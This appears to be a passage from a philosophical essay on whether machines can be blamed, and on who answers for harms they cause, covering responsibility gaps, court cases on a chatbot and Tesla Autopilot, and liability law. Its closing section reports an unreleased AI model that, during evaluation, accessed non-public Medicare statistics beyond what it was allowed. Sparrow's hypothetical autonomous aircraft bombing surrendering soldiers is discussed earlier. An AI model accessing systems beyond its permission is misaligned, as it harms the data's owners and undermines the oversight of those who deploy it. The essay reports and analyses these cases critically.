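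This kind of blame consists of disapproving of an agent and thinking badly of it because of what it did. If Babila steps on your foot because she wants to hurt you, you may fairly think she is cruel. You would not think so of Abegail, who steps on it because someone pushed her. The blame need not include resentment, and it does not imply that anyone deserves punishment. It can still serve a purpose, such as protesting what happened or starting a discussion about it.

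Altehenger and colleagues take their test from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. An *intrinsic desire* is a desire for something for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy for an action if one of two things explains it:

- The agent has an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad.
- The agent lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good, such as not killing people.

The argument therefore requires that a car can have desires. On a simple functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as profitable. Arpaly and Schroeder prefer a theory based on learning. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella, who steps forward with her left foot. He steps back with his right, and she smiles. On this theory, if seeing her smile triggers a signal in his brain that makes him more likely to take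 that step again, he has an intrinsic desire for people to smile at him. A taxi that learns by reinforcement could desire profit in the same way. If desires are dispositions to feel pleasure, the case for Tesber is much weaker, and the paper claims only that we cannot rule out that Tesber has them.

This account does not reduce will to behaviour. Suppose another taxi drives over the man because mud on its camera hides him. It does exactly what Tesber does, but the collision does not express indifference, because the mud explains it. To tell the two taxis apart, we have to examine the mechanisms inside them, as Müller says we should. The account is permissive instead because it does not require feelings and because it does not matter where the desires came from. If neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless against his will, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. The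 paper uses this point to answer Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about design, though the answer works only for blame that makes no claim about what someone deserves to suffer.

Toddlers and dogs also lack many good desires, so the account might seem to blame them too. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a missing desire explains an action only if the agent could easily have had it. Similarly, a lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but aliens' failure to bring eternal life to Earth cannot. A dog could not easily have had a desire to avoid killing people, but Tesber could, because its programmers could easily have given it one.

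This makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend partly on its programmers' abilities. If nobody had known how to build a taxi that avoided killing people, Tesber could have made the same calculation in the same lane without being to blame. It seems strange for its character to depend on that, and the programmers' failure becomes more conspicuous than the car's. The paper's second answer is that blaming toddlers and dogs in this limited sense would not be so bad. This avoids the problem but shows how little blame in this sense implies.

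The comparison with Travis is persuasive partly because we assume Travis knew what death would mean for the man and did not care. Tesber may represent the man only as an obstacle that is easier to remove than to drive around. If a desire not to kill is merely a goal that reinforcement learning could instil, engineers could give Tesber good will by rewarding it for avoiding people. Véliz would say that a car without feelings does not care about anyone either way. Altehenger and colleagues reject her requirement but do not answer her in detail. Müller could accept that Tesber is "ruthless" in their sense and still deny that it broke an obligation, because this kind of blame makes no demand that Tesber could accept or refuse.

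### Do people blame machines?

Experiments suggest that many people hold robots morally accountable for their behaviour, at least to some degree. In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The session ended with a game, after which the robot wrongly told them they had not done well enough to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more accountable than they would a vending machine.

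Bertram Malle and colleagues compared how people judge a robot and a person in two online experiments in 2015, with 316 participants in total. In the story, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the man to divert the train, and blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so.

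In 2021, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments, each with 200 participants, about decisions on whether to grant defendants bail. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a person for the same decision, but they assigned the person more of other kinds of responsibility, including responsibilities for the future. Someone who gives a machine a high score for blame may therefore mean only that it caused the harm or made a bad decision, and may not regard it as a responsible agent in every sense.

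Even if all the participants had meant blame in the full sense, they could have been wrong. Bigman and colleagues, quoted in the trade publication HealthExec, explain why people might blame robots. People who are harmed and cannot find another person to hold responsible look for other agents, including companies and gods, and assume that these can have intentions. The researchers therefore predict that robots will seem more responsible as they cause more damage. If so, a delivery robot that did more damage because engineers had given it a stronger motor would attract more blame, even though its ability to choose or to know what it was doing had not changed.

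People also correct such reactions. Tollon describes someone who gets angry with a smartphone that stops working, then realises that the anger made no sense because the phone had malfunctioned, not misbehaved. This matters for arguments like Gogoshin's that start from our practices, because correcting the anger is as much a part of the practice as feeling it. An experiment that records only people's first reactions misses these corrections.

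### Status through relationships

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel doubt that we should look for a hidden fact that makes blame or concern correct. In 2009, Coeckelbergh argued that we attribute agency and responsibility to other people according to how they appear to us, without access to what is "really" inside them, and that we should treat robots the same way. Gunkel, who wrote *The Machine Question* (2012), has argued that people respond to a being when they meet it and look for its properties only afterwards. On this *relational view*, moral standing arises within relationships, so a robot that has spent years with a family could have a standing that an identical robot in a warehouse lacks.

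The view describes much of ordinary life. Parents treat a baby as someone to talk to long before it can understand them. But if relationships settle who has moral standing, that standing depends on people's habits, which can be terrible. In 1386, a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow executed for killing a child. If responsibility depended on how a community treats a being, the sow would have been responsible in Falaise but not in a community that treated pigs differently. Slaveholders denied moral standing to people they lived with every day. To say that they were wrong, we need to appeal to something about the enslaved people that their owners ignored, such as their ability to suffer and reason.

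Defenders of the relational view can answer that lists of properties have a bad record too, because slaveholders also claimed that the people they enslaved lacked reason, and that people often overcome such prejudices by getting to know someone, not by checking a list. Both points are fair, but the slaveholders' claim was false, and getting to know someone is partly a way of finding out what they are like. A man who spends years with a robot may likewise discover that it remembers his promises and points out when he breaks them, but also that robots of its kind praise every owner in the same words.

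## Who answers for what a machine does

If machines have no obligations, the obligations that concern them belong to people. Müller judges a machine as we judge a knife, by how well it serves its purpose, rather than blaming it. In the AI4Europe text, he uses "virtues" for the properties that make a thing serve its purpose well, such as a paring knife's sharpness and narrow blade. Cars and toasters can have virtues in the same sense. Their makers have the duty to make them good and are responsible if they fail.

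### Good as a knife is good

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a pruning knife has a function because it cuts vines better than any other tool. Aristotle later applied this idea to human beings in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A harpist's function is to play the harp, and a good harpist plays it well. Aristotle thought that if human beings as such have a function, it must be something that plants and other animals cannot do, and he concluded that it is to live by reason. A good human life consists in doing this well, and virtues such as courage are the character traits that make it possible.

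Müller infers that there is "no principled difference" between the virtues of people and those of things. Aristotle did see a difference, because he held that a person acts justly only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. A knife can be sharp without knowing or choosing anything. Müller needs this difference too, because it allows a car to be good without having duties.

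Judging a thing by its function also doesn't tell us whether the function is worthwhile. A thumbscrew that causes great pain without breaking the bone is a good thumbscrew, and a program that writes e-mails to cheat pensioners may be excellent at its job. Müller answers that the ultimate purpose of everything we make is the happiness of people and other animals. By that standard, the program is a bad machine even if it swindles well.

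This verdict is right, but it doesn't follow from the program's function, since its makers built it to take money, not to make pensioners happy. To reach it, Müller has to add a view about what machines ought to be for, and people disagree about that. A video app that keeps teenagers watching until two in the morning serves the company's purpose and gives the teenagers what they want at the time. To decide whether it is a good app, we need to know what a good life for a teenager is like.

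Judging a machine only by total happiness can also miss a wrong to one person. Suppose a delivery robot saves a thousand households ten minutes a day but keeps knocking over a man who walks with a stick. Even if the robot makes people happier overall, its makers owe it to him to stop it from knocking him over.

People other than makers have obligations too. If a customer stabs her husband with a good kitchen knife, the knife maker has done nothing wrong. Müller does mention users in 2021, and he divides responsibility further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A car maker is responsible for the car's technical safety, a driver for the driving, a mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the roads.

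### Harms that nobody could predict

We normally blame users who misuse a machine and makers who build it badly. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that, for some machines, neither may be responsible. Blaming makers works because they know what a machine will do if people follow the instructions. But some machines keep learning after they leave the factory. Engineers can read a rule that a colleague wrote, but they cannot tell from the numbers in a neural network what it will do in every situation, and further learning changes those numbers.

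One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns when and where people need it, and one day makes an executive miss an important appointment. He held that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that makers cannot control what they cannot predict. The result is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which it seems unfair to hold either the machine or any person responsible. He thought society could avoid such gaps only by giving up these machines, which he considered unrealistic.

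The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, we would want to try him for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we could charge when an autonomous aircraft does it.

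The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the weapon really makes its own decisions, the programmers also could not have controlled or predicted this decision. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander knew the risk when he sent the weapon out, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less his orders determine who dies. As for the machine itself, Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that we could punish a machine only if it could suffer. Since he believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

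Sparrow's argument oddly requires the weapon to be independent enough to relieve people of responsibility, but not independent enough to bear any itself. He accepts this and compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts for himself but is not fully responsible. Yet when a warlord gives a rifle to a ten-year-old, we blame the warlord for what the child does with it. The child's unpredictability makes it worse to have armed him. A commander who sends out a weapon that he knows he cannot predict seems to be to blame in much the same way.

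### What it would take to punish a machine

Whether we could punish a machine depends partly on what punishment is for. Semler accepts that punishment meant to make wrongdoers suffer seems to require consciousness. If punishment is meant to deter, engineers could make a self-driving car break the rules less often by adding fines to its cost formula. But the change would work just as well before the car had done anything wrong, so it is an adjustment and not a punishment, which has to be for an offence.

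Whether someone can be punished is a doubtful test of responsibility, however. Suppose a woman on her deathbed confesses that she let an innocent colleague go to prison for her theft. It is too late to punish her, but she is still to blame. Sparrow can answer that she is the kind of being that punishment could have affected. A machine that understood what it had done but could not suffer would be a harder case, because we would have to decide whether the capacity to suffer is necessary for blame or only for punishment.

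Danaher worries about a *retribution gap*. When a robot kills someone, people will want to punish somebody, but the robot is not a suitable target and its makers may not deserve it. People may then turn on a scapegoat, such as the technician who happened to be on duty.

### Is there really a gap?

Makers often know a good deal about the harm their machines will do, even if they cannot predict any particular accident. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its driverless buses will seriously injure one person for every 10 million kilometres they travel. If the buses cover 40 million kilometres a year, the company should expect about four serious injuries. Assuming that the accidents are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

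1 − e⁻⁴ ≈ 98%

Nobody can predict whom the buses will hit, but the company could foresee that people would get hurt, so it has to answer for its decision to run the buses at this level of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Thomas Simpson and Müller with a similar suggestion, made in 2016, that the real issue may be how to distribute risk. It also cites the risk theorist Sven Ove Hansson, who asks who is exposed to a risk, who may benefit from it and who makes the decisions. If cyclists bear the risk of the buses while the company makes the decisions and keeps the profit, the company has a lot to justify. It might manage that if human drivers would have injured ten people over the same distance.

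In that case, though, the company may have done nothing wrong, and then nobody is to blame for the cyclist's injury. One reply is that some harms are nobody's fault. If an oak falls on a walker the day after a careful inspection found it healthy, we call it an accident, not a responsibility gap. The comparison fits less well here because the company built the machine and makes money from it. That is a reason to make the company pay for the cyclist's treatment, but it doesn't make the company guilty.

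In 2022, Danaher went further and argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. A doctor who must choose which of two patients gets the only free ventilator may feel guilty whatever she does, and a machine could relieve her of the choice. The benefit would be dubious if the hospital had bought the machine to avoid answering to the family of the patient who went without.

Blame is harder to assign for kinds of harm that nobody had imagined. The bus company could estimate its accident rate from tests, but the developers of a language model with tools cannot list everything the model might do. They know this and still choose to connect the model to other people's computers, and they may be to blame for that choice. But the blame might be much smaller than the harm, especially if they took precautions that seemed sensible at the time. Whatever remains of Matthias's gap is probably in cases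 like this.

The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are worth worrying about. In 2022, he challenged those who believe in them to explain exactly when they arise and why they would matter. In 2021, Müller wrote simply that the makers are responsible, but his revised encyclopedia article leaves open whether AI truly challenges the way we assign responsibility or only causes temporary confusion.

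### A chatbot's promise and a driver's phone

Courts have to decide who pays, even when it is unclear whether anyone deserves blame. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. According to another page of the website, the airline did not reduce fares after travel. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

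In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". That was his interpretation of a defence that Air Canada never explained. The defence would have been odd even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers.

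Rivers held that a chatbot is just part of a website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website. He ordered Air Canada to pay because it had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not merely because the answer was wrong. He also found that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay only 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and other courts do not have to follow the tribunal's decisions. But the reasoning fits Müller's view closely, because the duty of care belonged to the company and not to the chatbot.

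A much larger case in Florida involved a driver as well as a company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to supervise it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) while bending down to look for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

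In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The jury assigned no share to Autopilot itself. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was a little over $42 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

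In a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla claimed that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. The victims' lawyers had named three faults in the design: Autopilot could operate on a road of that kind, it checked the driver's attention only by whether his hands were on the wheel, and the automatic brakes reacted only to obstacles in the car's lane.

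Under Florida law, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. This resembles Müller's test for a good knife, except that the maker's purpose is not the only standard. A maker can foresee that drivers who trust a system called Autopilot will sometimes look away.

Consumers also base their expectations on what the maker tells them. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a video whose caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The footage later turned out to be staged.

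Business groups have taken Tesla's side. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a manufacturer does not insure the public against every injury from its products. Brakes that also reacted to objects beside the road, for example, might stop the car for something harmless and cause a rear-end crash. The groups also fear that companies will leave out new safety features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. These are fair reasons not to demand a foolproof car, but they do not show that Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive.

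The punitive damages are harder to defend than the division of fault. Tesla says Florida law requires a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. That standard is close to moral blame and demands far more than a design that could have been better. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and in November it was still asking a higher court to throw the verdict out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

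### "The AI did it" as a defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

A company sued in California can no longer defend itself by saying that the machine decided for itself. It can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. Matthias's point about prediction can therefore still come up in court, as a question about what the company could have foreseen.

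The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 deals with learning machines more directly. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale when they judge whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So unexpected behaviour, which Matthias thought would free the maker from responsibility, does not protect the maker from liability under the directive.

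It can be very hard to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume that there was one unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is much narrower than Matthias's argument, because it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the maker predicted. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so Moffatt, who lost only money, could not have used it.

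These laws support Müller's claim that people answer for machines, but they do not show that his reason for it is right. A legislature could make manufacturers liable simply because they can afford insurance and are best able to prevent accidents. It could do so even if machines were moral agents, much as the law makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work.

### Electronic persons

Legislators have also considered making the machine itself pay. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider ways to compensate people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

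Making robots legal persons need not imply that they have minds, since companies are legal persons too, but it raises a practical problem. Suppose a robot has a fund of €200,000, presumably provided by its manufacturer or owner as a kind of insurance, and causes an injury that will cost €5 million to treat. If the robot alone is liable, the victim gets €200,000 and those who profited from the robot owe nothing more. A company could even have a reason to assign its riskiest work to the robots with the smallest funds. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the manufacturer liable as well, but the robot's legal status would then add little.

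In April 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because they thought it overestimated what robots could do. The Commission never proposed a law to create electronic persons. In 2020, the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The new directive places liability on manufacturers and other businesses.

### An apology in Sydney

When a machine does something its makers did not intend, the makers have to answer for it, as an incident in Australia in 2026 shows. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, while the company was evaluating it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learnt of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when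 it e-mailed a publicly available address. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records.

On 6 October, a parliamentary inquiry questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon began with an apology and said OpenAI should have handled its responsibilities better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The committee held the company, rather than the model, to account by questioning an executive who acts on its behalf.

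Journalists had called the model "rogue", which can make the machine sound like the wrongdoer. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Wasserziehr shares Véliz's worry that such talk lets the makers escape blame, though the word did not help OpenAI do so in Sydney.

Kwon called the breach accidental, and if nobody at OpenAI had foreseen it, Matthias might see a responsibility gap here. But the late notice resulted from decisions people made, and had nothing to do with the model being unpredictable. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he thought staff had seen the matter as a technical one and so had contacted technical counterparts instead of ministers. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI,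 which alone had the facts, had not reported it.

Kwon said that the access itself should not have happened, and that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and tests. The new procedures allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This improvement suggests that OpenAI could have taken more care from the start, though it doesn't prove that the company was at fault for not anticipating this particular risk.

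An apology to a committee does not penalise the company. In October, the Australian government was considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government was also examining whether the breach had broken Australian law. Offences of unauthorised access usually require someone to have intended to gain access. If no employee intended to, and the law does not recognise intentions in a model, a prosecution could fail even though nobody disputes which company owned the model.
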